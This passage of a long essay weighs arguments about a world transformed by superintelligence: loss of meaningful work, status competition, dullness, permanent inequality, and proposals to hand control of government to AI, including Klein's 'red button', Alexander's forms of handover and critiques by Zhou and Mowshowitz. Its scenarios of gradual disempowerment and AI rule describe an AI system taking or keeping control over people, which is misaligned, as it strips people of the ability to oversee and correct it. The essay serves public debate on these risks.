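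Lederman's next candidate is service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs. He thinks such work is good in itself and makes the worker's own life go better, and he accepts that a post-instrumental world would have none of it. Here he disagrees with Amodei and Altman. Amodei has suggested that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting, and Altman made a similar point in his remark about fake jobs. Lederman agrees that later generations will be content, as both comparisons suggest, but their contentment wouldn't show that nothing of value had been lost. The hunters' descendants also found other work that somebody needed, such as farming, while a post-instrumental world would have no such work.

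However, he does not think the loss would outweigh the gains. He calls those who believe nothing could compensate for it "hardline pessimists", and he thinks the young Marx would have been one of them. In notebooks from 1844, Marx wrote that people come to recognise themselves in others, and fully realise their human nature, by producing what others need. They could not do this if nobody needed anything.

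Lederman replies that pessimists forget how bad most work is. Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, couldn't find a job that would leave him some time for himself. He cycled to Tibet and back instead, and his 2021 post in praise of "lying flat" started a movement among overworked young Chinese. Lederman also finds it strangely narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away your chance to be a hero.

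That accusation is fair against anyone who would have kept smallpox going so that vaccinators had work. But the vaccinators could move on to polio, and a critic can welcome the end of each particular need while dreading the end of the last one. The critic still has to say which needs should stay, and somebody would have to go on having them. Lederman's remarks about caring for children suggest that some needs, perhaps including a nine-year-old's trouble with fractions, are so small that the value of helping each other might outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better.

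Despite his dread, Lederman believes that a post-instrumental world could be much better than ours. It would still have love and friendship, and art better than any human has made. People could climb Olympus Mons on Mars, which is more than twice as tall as Everest. They could take up projects for their own sake, as Suits proposed. Each person would also still have to shape their own character, which Lederman thinks no machine could do for them.

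He still fears, as does Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that the projects of superintelligent machines would be as alien to him as ours are to a cockroach. He calls his own research a backwater, but he understands enough of what the leading scientists and artists are doing to feel part of a joint human effort. If he lost that feeling, a happy family or a good hobby wouldn't restore it, and a retired bus driver who follows the news from space telescopes would lose it just as a professor would. But this fear assumes that the machines couldn't explain their work, and a superintelligence might well explain its physics to the bus driver better than physicists explain theirs now.

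### Grief and status quo bias

The dread that remains for Lederman is grief. His parents-in-law live in a valley in the Italian Alps where the dialects are dying. The dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut porridge, which the young no longer learn. The old people miss the old way of life, but he has never heard them wish to go back fifty years, when meals were less certain. He thinks it is reasonable to grieve for something even if the world is better without it. He also suspects that people like him, who have built their identity on a profession, may never adapt, although their children will.

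Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, described a broader fear in *The other side of the tidal wave* (2023). Even if AI killed nobody, she expected it to end or badly disrupt much of what she liked about the world. Her examples included writing, learning, taking pride in skills and having friends she could be of some use to. She didn't trust the replacements to be good, and she doubted that anyone could reverse the change. Few of the things she listed are jobs, so an income wouldn't make up for losing them.

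An obvious objection is that both prefer the present because they are used to it, which is called status quo bias. A weaver in 1780 could have made a list like Grace's, and few people today would change places with him. The Financial Times' *The dystopian fantasy of uselessness*, by the director of a Cambridge institute, calls a related mistake the "presentist fallacy". Most of what we call work has existed for only a few decades, and our ancestors might have seen little meaning in sitting at a desk and sending emails. This is a good reply to someone defending office jobs, but a weaker one to Lederman, because the hunter, the weaver and the office worker all did something that other people needed.

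In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to detect the bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to have less of a thing, but not good to have more of it, owes an explanation of why the present amount is about right. People born in Lederman's Alpine village in 1910 washed their clothes at a public fountain, and they missed the gossip once they had washing machines. Critics who think we already have too little necessary work should want the fountain back. If they don't, they have to explain why machines should stop taking over necessary work at about today's level.

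A critic could answer that how much people are needed hardly matters until it gets close to zero. A woman with forty friends wouldn't be much happier with eighty or much unhappier with twenty, but she would be far worse off with none. If being needed is like that, someone can be glad of the washing machine and still object to a machine that does everything, without being biased toward the present. The answer works, but it makes the objection much narrower. The objection no longer applies to a world where people have no jobs but still need one another for a few things that matter.

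The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a more openly conservative idea, that we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could exchange it for a slightly better one. Most people feel this way about their friends. This would give Grace a reason to keep her friendships and skills, but other reasons can outweigh it, and it looks weak beside the child deaths that better medicine could prevent. Her doubt about reversing the change seems stronger to me than an appeal to attachment, because it doesn't assume that the present is better.

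 Someone who can't tell whether a change is an improvement has good reason to want one that people could undo.

### A court without work

Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, worries about what would replace work, though she doesn't think people need it to have meaningful lives. Many people who think about the subject expect human relationships to be what remains once machines can do everything else. Collier has read many memoirs from societies that were already organized around relationships, and she is afraid this prediction is right.

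The duke of Saint-Simon lived at the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, then the richest and most refined in Europe. He spent much of his life on lawsuits over questions such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. Courtiers like him went to the theatre to see who else was there and whether their clothes hinted at an allegiance in a feud. Catherine the Great was much more open-minded, but her memoirs describe the same kind of life in St Petersburg, where almost every conversation was a way of getting closer to someone powerful.

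Collier attributes this to people's need for respect. A job lets people earn respect through what they do, even if they wait tables or answer phones. Where work doesn't count, people get respect from belonging to the right family or circle, and they put their energy into policing who belongs.

A court that ranked people by birth and favour is a poor model of universal plenty, though, as Collier partly acknowledges. The courtiers inherited centuries-old feudal institutions, while our own society would begin from "a much saner starting point". They also competed for scarce things. The king gave out land and offices, and a French nobleman who went into trade could lose his rank, so pleasing the king was one of the few careers open to him. A universal high income that arrived whatever anyone thought of you would remove much of the reason to flatter. If it depended on the goodwill of a ruler or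 a company, Versailles would be a better comparison. Not everyone with a private income lived like Saint-Simon, either. Charles Darwin, for example, had family money and never needed a job.

Collier's modern examples come from two sociologists. Susan Ostrander studied upper-class women in a Midwestern American city in the 1980s. Only one of them had a job, and most of the others spent their time raising money for operas and hospitals from people they already knew. About a third disliked doing it, and one admitted that the satisfying part was the "illusion of being useful". Collier thinks their lives were pleasant but small. Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958. They took little interest in their jobs and lived for evenings of talk with relatives and childhood friends. They were warm and loyal, but they might bully a boy for doing too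 well at school.

The West Enders were poor and had jobs, so idleness can't explain their narrowness. Like the dukes, they got their respect from the group. Paid employment is only one way to earn respect from strangers. In *Life Matters*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) wants societies to create other ways, in which prestige depends on performance. Someone who turned up reliably would get a say in how things were run, and someone who taught a craft would gain standing. If that worked, it would answer Collier without giving anybody a job. Her argument doesn't count against curing disease, since she doesn't object to comfort alone. She also says she would be relieved if this were the worst problem AI caused.

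The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Assistant to the Regional Manager*, takes the same rivalry as a reason not to fear boredom. When Bloom was a new assistant professor, an old colleague tearfully told him that he had never made full professor. The promotion would have brought the man no extra money and more committee work, which he hated. Bloom expects such disappointments to outlast scarcity, so people might be miserable in utopia but would still have something to struggle for. Saint-Simon never lacked a purpose. A critic can't easily claim both that people would have nothing to strive for and that they would spend their lives striving over hats. The critic can still object that hats aren't worth the effort, but that objection is about which purposes people would have.

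### Merely dull

In *Blahtopias*, the blogger Ozy Brennan (2026) uses the lawsuits over headgear as an example of a world that isn't horrible, just "kind of blah". In another example, many people freed from work might spend all day scrolling through videos, pornography and gambling that an algorithm had tailored to each of them. The algorithm would be good at keeping them scrolling, but they wouldn't feel good about it when they stopped. They would also have little to say to each other, because nobody else would have watched the same things.

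Brennan's friends aren't worried, since they would choose something better, such as learning blacksmithing, Hindi or quantum physics, or staging a Greek tragedy with its original music reconstructed. Brennan believes them, but points out that they are unusually curious and determined, and that everyone else should have a good life too. The same reply applies to Darwin, whose example shows what leisure allows but not what most people would do with it.

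Frey thinks AI companions could take up the time and the appetite for company that people now spend on one another. These companions make no demands, and he writes that convenience tends to win even when people know the alternative is better for them. He also sees a threat to meaning in being replaced by AI, which only has to be adequate and cheaper to make someone irrelevant. He thinks losing your place to something mediocre is more humiliating than losing it to something extraordinary. Finally, he thinks meaning comes from effort towards a chosen goal, such as raising a child or mastering a craft, so a machine that removes the difficulty may remove the meaning too.

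The humiliation falls mainly on paid work, because employers compare costs in a way that friends at supper do not. The point about effort applies to everything people do, but it supports the value of difficulty rather than of being needed, and artificial purpose can supply difficulty. Frey agrees that people would go on running, cooking and building furniture. He doubts that this would help people whose sense of worth came entirely from their profession, since accounting has no tradition of amateurs. Applied to all of life, the point about effort would even count against curing disease, because some patients are proud of the effort they put into recovering. The companions and the feeds already exist, and a job mostly limits the hours people can spend on them.

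Brennan accepts that nobody in such a world would be tortured and that some people would probably have a nice time. If that world had also stopped children dying of malaria, most parents would choose it over the present one. So its dullness is a better reason to want a different future than to keep the world as it is.

Brennan considers the charge that calling some lives dull imposes the tastes of West Coast intellectuals on people who like TikTok, and replies that moralists have agreed for thousands of years that loved ones, simple pleasures and satisfying work make people happy. But the same moralists condemned plenty of lives that Brennan would defend, including Brennan's own, so their agreement can't settle which lives are dull. Brennan's better answer is to ask whether people like the lives they lead. That test distinguishes someone who scrolls all day and wishes she hadn't from a contented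 eccentric.

One of Brennan's early readers raised a case where asking someone whether she likes her life wouldn't help much. A parent might find it easier to put a toddler in front of a machine than to play with her, and as she grew up, she might keep finding the machine easier company than other children. At twenty, she could sincerely say she liked her life without ever having found out what else she might have liked.

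## The case that people who are not needed lose control

People can like their lives and still have no say in what happens to their society. Klein doubts that people will ever run out of things to do, but he can easily imagine them gradually handing control to machines and ending up comfortable but powerless.

### The red button

Klein asks Americans to imagine a big red button that would make China by far the strongest country on earth. Respekt's *Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly*, a Czech translation of the opening of Klein's essay, uses the word "hyperpower". China would race ahead of the United States in technology, manufacturing and wealth. Its science would become so advanced, and its workforce of people and robots so large, that Americans would have only a vague idea of what was happening at the frontier.

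In return, Americans would be richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and wonderful entertainment. Machines would do their work, drugs would keep their spirits up, and they might live long, luxurious lives without ever needing a job. But once they gave up control, they could never get it back. Klein asks whether they would press the button. He thinks the AI companies' visionaries are describing a more extreme version of the same deal, with AI in China's place.

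The deal provides plenty of comfort, so anyone who hesitates to accept it must care about something else as well. They may also hesitate because it is permanent. Many people would accept a generous arrangement for ten years but refuse the same arrangement if it lasted for ever.

The choice of China makes the result harder to interpret, though, because China is a rival with its own interests. Nothing would force it to keep Americans rich after they had pressed the button, so a reader may refuse because she doesn't believe Klein's assurance that the rewards would come. An AI that does what its makers intend would have no rival interests, although its makers might have them.

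New Zealanders already live with part of the deal. They are fairly rich, foreigners make most of the discoveries they benefit from, and they have almost no influence over what the great powers do. Few of them would accept much lower incomes to make New Zealand a superpower, so living in a country that isn't the strongest doesn't seem terrible. But New Zealanders elect their own government, and Klein doesn't say whether Americans would still govern America after pressing the button. The deal looks much better if they would.

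The button also makes the decision look simpler than it would be. Klein expects what he calls a gradual loss of control, in which nobody ever faces the whole choice. A company lets AI make more of its management decisions because its competitors do. An army lets AI choose targets because it is faster, and an AI company lets its models design their successors because a rival would otherwise overtake it. Companies and armies that resist fall behind. Klein sees a small everyday version of this in Muse, an assistant from Meta that has topped Apple's app charts for weeks. Its model is fairly simple, but people find it useful because they give it access to their email, calendars and bank accounts, where it can act for them.

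A person can still delete Muse, but a company that has dismissed its managers, or an army that has forgotten how to fight without AI, would find it much harder to go back. There may never be a day when refusing AI is both easy and obviously right.

Klein also thinks control depends on understanding. After OpenAI published its hundreds of mathematical results, the newly formed Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 1,000 members, responded that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work. Klein imagines AI systems continuing for years, solving problems and using the solutions to pose and solve harder ones, until no human can follow. In this scenario, people still get better materials and cheaper energy. He asks how this differs from the present, when he can't follow even his father's mathematics, and answers mainly that it feels fundamentally different.

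Klein can't check his father's proofs, but other mathematicians can, and some of them would enjoy finding a mistake. If nobody could check the machines' work, the public would have to trust it. This would be a bigger problem for a plan to reorganise the economy or fight a war than for a proof or a drug. A simple computer program can verify a proof, and doctors can test a drug on patients without knowing why it works, but people would have to judge whether a plan served them before they saw the results.

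### A ruler who means well

Some people who build AI expect humanity to give up control anyway. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with a man at a big AI lab who thought a benevolent AI would end up ruling humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he couldn't see another one after superintelligence, and he thought it much better than everyone dying.

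It is hard to say how common his view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, but Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing it. Executives reject the idea in public. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He wants AI to give everyone more agency, which he admits probably requires the whole industry to leave its default path.

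*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) is the angriest refusal. Jack Despain Zhou, who blogs as Tracing Woodgrains, had mostly stayed out of arguments about AI, but his daughter was about to be born and he didn't want her to grow up in a future somebody else had designed. He wrote "I do not consent" in response to Alexander's suggestion that people should ask an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence to arrange the universe as it saw fit. The "Glaude" in the title seems to be a cross between God and Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

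Zhou begins with conflict within a single person. A man may want both to finish his novel and to stay in bed, and different wishes win on different mornings. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on that. He called this their coherent extrapolated volition. Zhou denies that anyone has one. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills struggling for control, and that the struggle is often productive. In his view, a ruler who ended it permanently would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject their defeat.

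Suppose a town disagrees about whether to allow cars in its centre. The losing side can campaign and try to win the next election. A benevolent AI might find a compromise that suited both sides better than anything the council could devise, but if its ruling was final, the people who still disliked it could not change it. Amodei relies on a similar principle in the denial that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints. Amodei writes that advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since ancient Greece, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up self-determination for such decisions. He thinks the same argument applies word for word to government by AI, though he is happy for AI to design a cancer drug from start to finish.

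A defender of the benevolent ruler could say that the ruler would know all this. If people valued arguing about cars, it would let them argue and vote, and it would step in only to prevent a massacre. Most people would probably notice little change. But the town would be voting with the ruler's permission. Nobody minds when parents let a small child choose her own clothes, because she will grow up and stop needing their permission. Elon Musk has said that people will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives, which would mean that they never outgrow the need for permission.

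Zhou claims that no good outcome is possible when anyone takes absolute power. The loss of self-determination he identifies is real, but he hasn't shown that it outweighs everything else. A mother whose child is dying of malaria under a corrupt government has little self-determination to lose, and she might think a kind and competent ruler was a good outcome. His objection is strongest where people already govern themselves reasonably well.

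He also fears that people will lose their distinctive voices, and he already sees this happening with current AI. When he gives Anthropic's Fable 5.2 his unpublished essays, or even ten or twelve messages from his own conversations with Claude, it often identifies him as the writer. He is rather proud of this, because it means he has developed a voice of his own. But he now hears Claude's voice in YouTube videos, conference slides and articles that supposedly serious people send him to publish. He calls the effect "Claudyceps", after the fungus that takes over the bodies of insects. He thinks AI can make real art, and he admires a few people who use it to make strange and new work, but he expects most people to drift towards the same style.

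The man with the slides presumably wanted to save an evening, and no ruler imposed that style on him. His case supports Klein's gradual story better than the fear of an AI god, and it suggests that people could lose control of their own words without any change in who governs them. That kind of loss is also easier to reverse, since the man could write his next talk himself.

### What workers can refuse to do

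The discussion so far has assumed that people would get the comforts of abundance. A more practical objection is that people who have lost control may not get them.

In August 1980, the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator, five months before she was due to retire. Her colleagues went on strike to demand her return. The strike spread to hundreds of workplaces, and by the end of the month Poland's communist government had agreed to allow independent trade unions. The government had an army and held no free elections, but it needed the ships and coal that the workers produced. Their power had limits, and the government imposed martial law the following year. But if machines had built the ships, the workers would have had very little power in the first place.

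Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which is human effort, and capital, which includes factories, data centres and software. Owners of capital today usually need other people's labour to get much out of it, so they have to pay wages, and they lose money during a strike. Governments also depend on workers for soldiers and taxes on wages, and they do better against rival countries if their people are healthy and educated. Even a selfish ruler therefore has some reason to build schools.

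If AI can do any job, a business owner can buy more machines instead of hiring people, so a strike costs her nothing. The government collects its revenue from the owners of the machines and has more reason to listen to them than to everyone else. If robots do the policing, it also doesn't need police officers willing to face a crowd. Adam Smith observed that we get our dinner because the butcher and the baker look after their own interests. People with no useful labour to sell would get dinner only if an owner, a government or an AI chose to provide it.

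Money would also buy more than it does now. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Musk founded SpaceX, and for most of its history it had far more money behind it, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Very good engineers are rare and hard for an outsider to recognise, and they often care more about a project than about a higher salary. But a company could run as many copies of a very good AI engineer as it could pay for chips to run them on. A poor founder with a brilliant team would then have no advantage over a rich one, and people without power would lose an important way to gain it.

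Pensioners are a difficult case for this argument. They can't strike, but politicians in many countries are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. People would still have the vote in a world without work, and they would have more time for politics. The worry is that votes might not protect them for long if they had nothing else to bargain with.

Oil states give some idea of what could happen, because their governments can live off a resource that takes few workers to extract. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and its citizens share the proceeds through a public fund and generous services. In Equatorial Guinea, which was a dictatorship when it found oil, the ruling family got very rich while most people stayed poor. Norway suggests that good institutions can survive wealth that doesn't depend on workers. But most Norwegians still had jobs, and their government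 still needed them for everything except the oil.

### Fortunes that never change places

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander discusses *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge that predicts inequality would become permanent. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can rise by working. Everyone also gets about equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone earns about the same return.

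A person who starts with wealth W and earns a return r each year has W × (1 + r)^t after t years. The growth factor is the same for everyone, so the ratio between two people's wealth stays constant. If one woman starts with a billion dollars and another with $10,000, the first will stay 100,000 times as rich as the second for as long as both leave their money invested, however fast the economy grows.

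People might enter the age of superintelligence much more unequal than they are now, because shares in AI companies could rise enormously in the years just before it. In the essay, children of the future explain that a family is important because an uncle was on the technical staff at OpenAI. The essay's best case is a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, where everyone lives well but no one's ambitions extend beyond their own social circle.

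Alexander finds the argument less compelling after listing ways it could fail. Rich people might divide their fortunes among thousands of children. There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, so plutocrats who settled other planets might have to compete for subjects by offering them good conditions. He also imagines a basic income of $50,000 a year during a brief period when investments grow a thousandfold annually. Someone who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later, though a billionaire would have $1 trillion by then, still 40,000 times as much.

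Of the possibilities, he takes taxation most seriously. Voters might tolerate billionaires while they believe capitalism needs them, but lose patience once those billionaires are immortal and unemployed. Suppose a wealth tax keeps the return on large fortunes at 20 percent a year while the economy grows at 25 percent. After 50 years, a fortune that began at one percent of the economy would be far larger in dollars, but its share would have fallen to about an eighth of one percent.

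This would work if voters could still make the government collect the tax and the government could make the owners pay. Alexander sees some hope in a world with several strong AI companies, none able to overthrow the state. He also suggests checking whom each AI is trained to obey when its company and the government disagree, since early on a request from the White House might be enough to settle that. Having AI obey the government would help against a company that wanted to seize power, but it would make things worse if the danger came from the president.

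OpenAI once offered a different safeguard, which capped early investors' returns at a hundred times their stake and gave any further profit to its nonprofit arm. Alexander thought this was about as responsible as an AI company could be, and he was alarmed that OpenAI planned to change it. The company has since removed the cap, which suggests that promises about sharing future wealth may not last until the wealth arrives.

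### A small share of a very large economy

Permanent inequality need not mean poverty. The world economy now produces roughly $14,000 a year per person. If output grew a thousandfold and the owners of the machines kept 99 percent of it, the remaining one percent would come to $140,000 a year for every person. If output grew only a hundredfold, the same one percent would give everyone today's average income.

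Even one percent could be hard to get, since rich countries have had trouble giving less. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for them to give 0.7 percent of their national income in foreign aid, and as a group they have never reached it. They now give about 0.3 percent, while spending around a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and benefits for their own people. Surely one of several reasons for the difference is that a farmer in Malawi can't vote or strike in Germany.

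Even so, the reply is fairly strong. If owners were only as generous to everyone else as rich countries are to poor ones, a thousandfold increase in output would provide about $42,000 a year for each person. A hundredfold increase would provide about $4,200, which would greatly improve the lives of the world's poorest people but be disastrous for most people in France. Much therefore depends on how far output grows and whether the owners keep giving. Even if the average income were high, some people could be left out. A government might pay only its own citizens, or exclude prisoners and political enemies, and the people excluded could do little about it.

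### What stays scarce

Some things would remain scarce at any level of wealth. If 10,000 families each want one of the 1,000 houses overlooking a bay, and everyone becomes ten times as rich, everyone can bid ten times as much and the same 1,000 families get the houses. Building more wouldn't help, because the new houses would block the view. Rank is scarcer still, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth.

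Critics of post-scarcity sometimes add health, energy and security to the list. Health doesn't really belong there, because people whom medicine keeps well don't need ever more of it, and one person's good health takes nothing from another's. Energy is finite, but the sun supplies so much that only very large projects would run short. Security is closer to a positional good, because the weapons that make one country feel safe often make another feel threatened.

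Alexander doesn't think inequality would be very malign if it only meant that some people owned more prestige goods, such as land on Earth or relics from before superintelligence. He suggests that a man who badly wants to be the richest person around could live in a simulation where he was. That may be good enough for paintings and yachts, but land is different because people need to live near each other. The man whose father mixes up his pills might have an income of $140,000 and still be unable to afford a flat in his father's city if people with a thousand times as much wanted to live there.

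Influence over shared decisions is also positional, so economic growth doesn't increase it. One percent of the output of an economy a thousand times larger than today's would be ten times everything the world now produces. But if the owners of the machines have 99 percent of the say in how a country is run, everyone else still has only one percent, however rich they become. Growth is therefore an answer to the fear of poverty, but not to Klein or Zhou.

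### How much control people have now

The usual reply, which Hanania makes in *Humans Were Never in Control*, is that ordinary people don't have much control to lose. An American voter's chance of deciding a presidential election is usually about one in tens of millions. Hardly anyone has any influence on interest rates, and most people who have ever lived had no vote at all. They found meaning in their families, friends and villages, and many would have been puzzled to hear that they needed to matter to the whole world.

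This is a good reply to someone who thinks life is worthless without a part in directing history. It also fits how most people spend their time. The man teaching his daughter fractions isn't thinking about whether he influences geopolitics. A dependable income would give him more control over his own day than he had when he worked.

But people who have little influence individually can still have control together. Walentynowicz had almost no influence over Poland by herself. She got her job back because thousands of people with as little influence stopped work at the same time, and the government couldn't manage without them. The villagers who lived meaningful lives without any power couldn't stop a lord from taking their grain in a bad year, and some of them starved.

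## The argument that critics of this future should oppose building superintelligence

Someone who shares any of these worries still has to decide what to ask for. She might want a gentler version of the promised future, in which machines cure diseases and make everyone rich while people keep the work and the decisions that matter most to them. There is an argument that she can't have it, and that she should therefore oppose building superintelligence altogether. It goes like this:

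1. A superintelligence would do all important work, and make all important decisions, better than people could.
2. People might agree to keep some of this for themselves. But if anyone could still delegate to the machine, those who did would beat those who didn't, and the agreement would collapse.
3. If the machine itself stopped people from delegating, the agreement might last, but it would be a pretence, because people would be in charge only as long as the machine held back.
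4. A gentler version would therefore turn into the future she dislikes or merely disguise it. If she thinks that future is bad, she should argue against building superintelligence, and not for a gentler version.

Both supporters and opponents of building superintelligence could use this argument. An enthusiast could tell critics that their complaints amount to wanting a ban, hoping they find that too extreme. Someone who fears extinction could use it to persuade the same critics to support a ban. Essays by Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz supply most of the argument's parts, though the two disagree about whether handover would be bad.

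### Alexander's defence of handover

Alexander's *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026, defends handover against people who confuse it with a worse view, "successionism", which holds that AIs should take over from humans, killing them or trampling on their interests. He says successionism sums up what AI safety opposes. Handoverism, as he defines it, still puts human interests first, but allows that AIs which share our aims might serve those interests best if they were in control. He finds this plausible.

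He thinks it sounds worse than it is because many people see the state as the highest expression of a nation's life and want one of their own to lead it. He prefers the liberal view that the state is a service provider, supplying public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would eventually use them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

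Alexander describes five forms of handover, starting with the weakest. He calls it "Kemalist AI", presumably after Kemal Atatürk, whose army long regarded itself as the guardian of the Turkish republic. Would-be tyrants fail today partly because they need soldiers to cooperate. An army of machines has to take orders from someone, and if it obeys the president, he can stage a coup whenever he likes. If he needs the consent of the Speaker and the top generals, they can all stage one together. A rule that 51 percent of voters must personally approve every order would prevent this, but Alexander doubts that anyone would adopt it. He would rather have AI soldiers that believe in democracy. He admits that this is already a form of handover, since the government would ultimately depend on what its machines valued.

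Alexander then imagines an AI called Claude 10 running for president in 2028 against JD Vance, Gavin Newsom and other familiar politicians. It can't lie, wants nothing for itself, knows when to defer to the public, and has policies closer to the reader's own than any rival's. He asks whether the reader would vote for it. He expects people to answer that it would secretly be evil, and asks them to suppose that it wouldn't.

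In his third form, the "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI on her political views. The AI votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate with everyone else's AI, and she can overrule it on any issue. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* lists the other two forms as "Night Watchman" and "God". Zhou refused to consent to the last of these.

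These forms differ greatly in how much people would give up. A voter could choose Claude 10 for four years and vote it out in 2032, like any other president. She could still refuse to press Klein's red button without contradicting herself, because the button is permanent. The presidential example is therefore a good argument that a machine could hold high office, but a much weaker argument for letting it stay there forever.

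### Mowshowitz's conclusion

Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handover, and he believes that most AI companies and their leaders know how deeply unwanted it is. But to him, every alternative he has heard looks either worse than handover or too unstable to last. He sums up the companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". In his view, they talk vaguely about doing something democratic and hope that people, with help from wiser AIs, will work out the rest later.

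On December 3, a day before he published that essay, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He argued that if nobody can find a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, one that does what its makers intend, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

This argument is close to the one set out above but narrower, because Mowshowitz is concerned with who makes the decisions. A nurse who minds that her patients no longer need her has a different complaint. She might be happy for people to keep all the decisions, but that wouldn't help her. Mowshowitz also opposes building superintelligence because he sees no grounds for thinking anyone could align it. If somebody solved that problem, his case would rest entirely on the claim that no good arrangement would last.

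Alexander's essay supports the claim that machines might make better decisions than people, but he uses it to reassure people about handing over control. He does support a global pause, but for reasons of survival. A critic who uses his premise to argue against superintelligence therefore has to explain why better government would be bad, and Alexander does not think it would be.

### Better at deciding what?

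A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly all work, except where the customer wants a human, as with massages and wedding speeches. It is less clear whether it would be better at making decisions, because they depend on what people want as well as on the facts.

Suppose a town has enough money for either a swimming pool or a library. A machine could forecast how many people would use each, what repairs would cost and how many children would learn to swim. It might find a cheaper site that left enough money for both. But if the town were still evenly split over which to build, greater intelligence wouldn't show which side was right.

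Most political decisions aren't like that, and Alexander's complaint about existing politics is serious. He describes the sneaky ballot proposals that interest groups put to voters in California, and parodies them with an End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and ten billion dollars on its sponsor. A voter's AI would read the whole bill. Alexander also thinks people should mourn the lives that better politicians would have saved, and a voter who insists on human government has to accept that people may keep dying because of its failures.

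An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends handing off control to "philosophically reflective" AIs. It argues that they would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly, or nearly so, and less likely to make a horrendous moral error. The essay responds to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that far more beings might suffer worse exclusion without a handoff, since many future minds may be digital and have no rights.

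If there are correct answers about how to treat animals or digital minds, a machine might well find them first. People have been confidently wrong about slavery, so our record is a weak reason to leave these decisions to us. But the machine could tell us the answers and let us act on them. The reply about digital minds would justify giving them votes alongside ours, and the essay calls basic political rights for AIs one of the most promising ways to hand off, but the reply isn't enough to justify taking the final say away from people.

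The claim that machines would decide better is therefore strong where people agree on what they want and weaker where they don't. But a company or an army can defeat its rivals without making morally better decisions, so the people who delegate decisions to machines might win anyway.

### Would those who delegate win?

In November, OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus*, an essay presented as the personal view of Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and make its products, all better than competitors whose human staff use AI. Its managers and owners then only slow it down, so they have a strong reason to hand over control. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, people will gradually lose control, as Klein fears, and the market may come to serve the demands of machines at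 least as much as those of people.

Ball doesn't want this to happen. He first gave the essay as a lecture at Harvard, where he urged his audience to reject the industry's quiet acceptance of such a future, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). His example is more useful to the argument because he dislikes where it leads. Mowshowitz quotes a writer at OpenAI, who posts as "roon" and sees the same pressure in the past. Roon thinks that willingness to bet on machines has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, and that organisations keep giving more of themselves to the process whatever their original goals.

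Those organisations still had people in charge, though. A bank that replaced its clerks with computers in the 1970s kept its board, so we can't tell from its success whether it would have done even better without one.

Delegating the management of something also differs from losing control of it. Millions of people own shares through pension funds and have never managed a company. If the owners of Ball's company can read the accounts and replace the system that runs it, they keep most of their power even though they no longer manage the company. The market would serve the machines' demands only if machines bought things for their own purposes, which an AI that does what its makers intend wouldn't do. The owners' power would mean little if they no longer understood the accounts, or if every change they made lost them money. A woman who hasn't overruled her AI representative for thirty years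 may likewise have forgotten how to tell when she should.

Laws can also stop people from gaining an advantage. Nineteenth-century mill owners argued that a cotton mill employing eight-year-olds at night would undercut one that didn't, and they were right, but governments banned the practice and the industry survived. A government could similarly require that a person approve every dismissal or prison sentence. It would have much more trouble restraining foreign rivals. From the 1630s, Japan's rulers allowed little contact with most of the outside world for more than two hundred years, until American warships that Japan could not match arrived in 1853. A country that kept human generals might hold out for much less time against one that didn't.

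If competition would break any rule that reserves decisions for people, it might also break a ban on building superintelligence, because whoever ignored the ban would gain even more. A supporter of the ban could answer that it is easier to enforce than such a rule. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres, which inspectors can find. Checking whether a manager has weighed an AI's advice or just signs whatever it recommends is much harder. Anyone who broke the ban would also need time to build a superintelligence, whereas a company that already had one could hand it every decision in an afternoon.

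That is a good answer, but it applies best to rules about who signs a decision. Some rules about AI may be easier to check. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to get reports on how much of the work that could lead to a handoff has already been automated. With those figures, a government could at least see a gradual handoff as it happened.

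### Would the rest be a pretence?

Competition would matter less if a superintelligence that shared our aims enforced the agreement. Nobody could win by delegating work to it, because it would refuse. The objection would then be that people were only pretending to be in charge, since the superintelligence could take over at any time.

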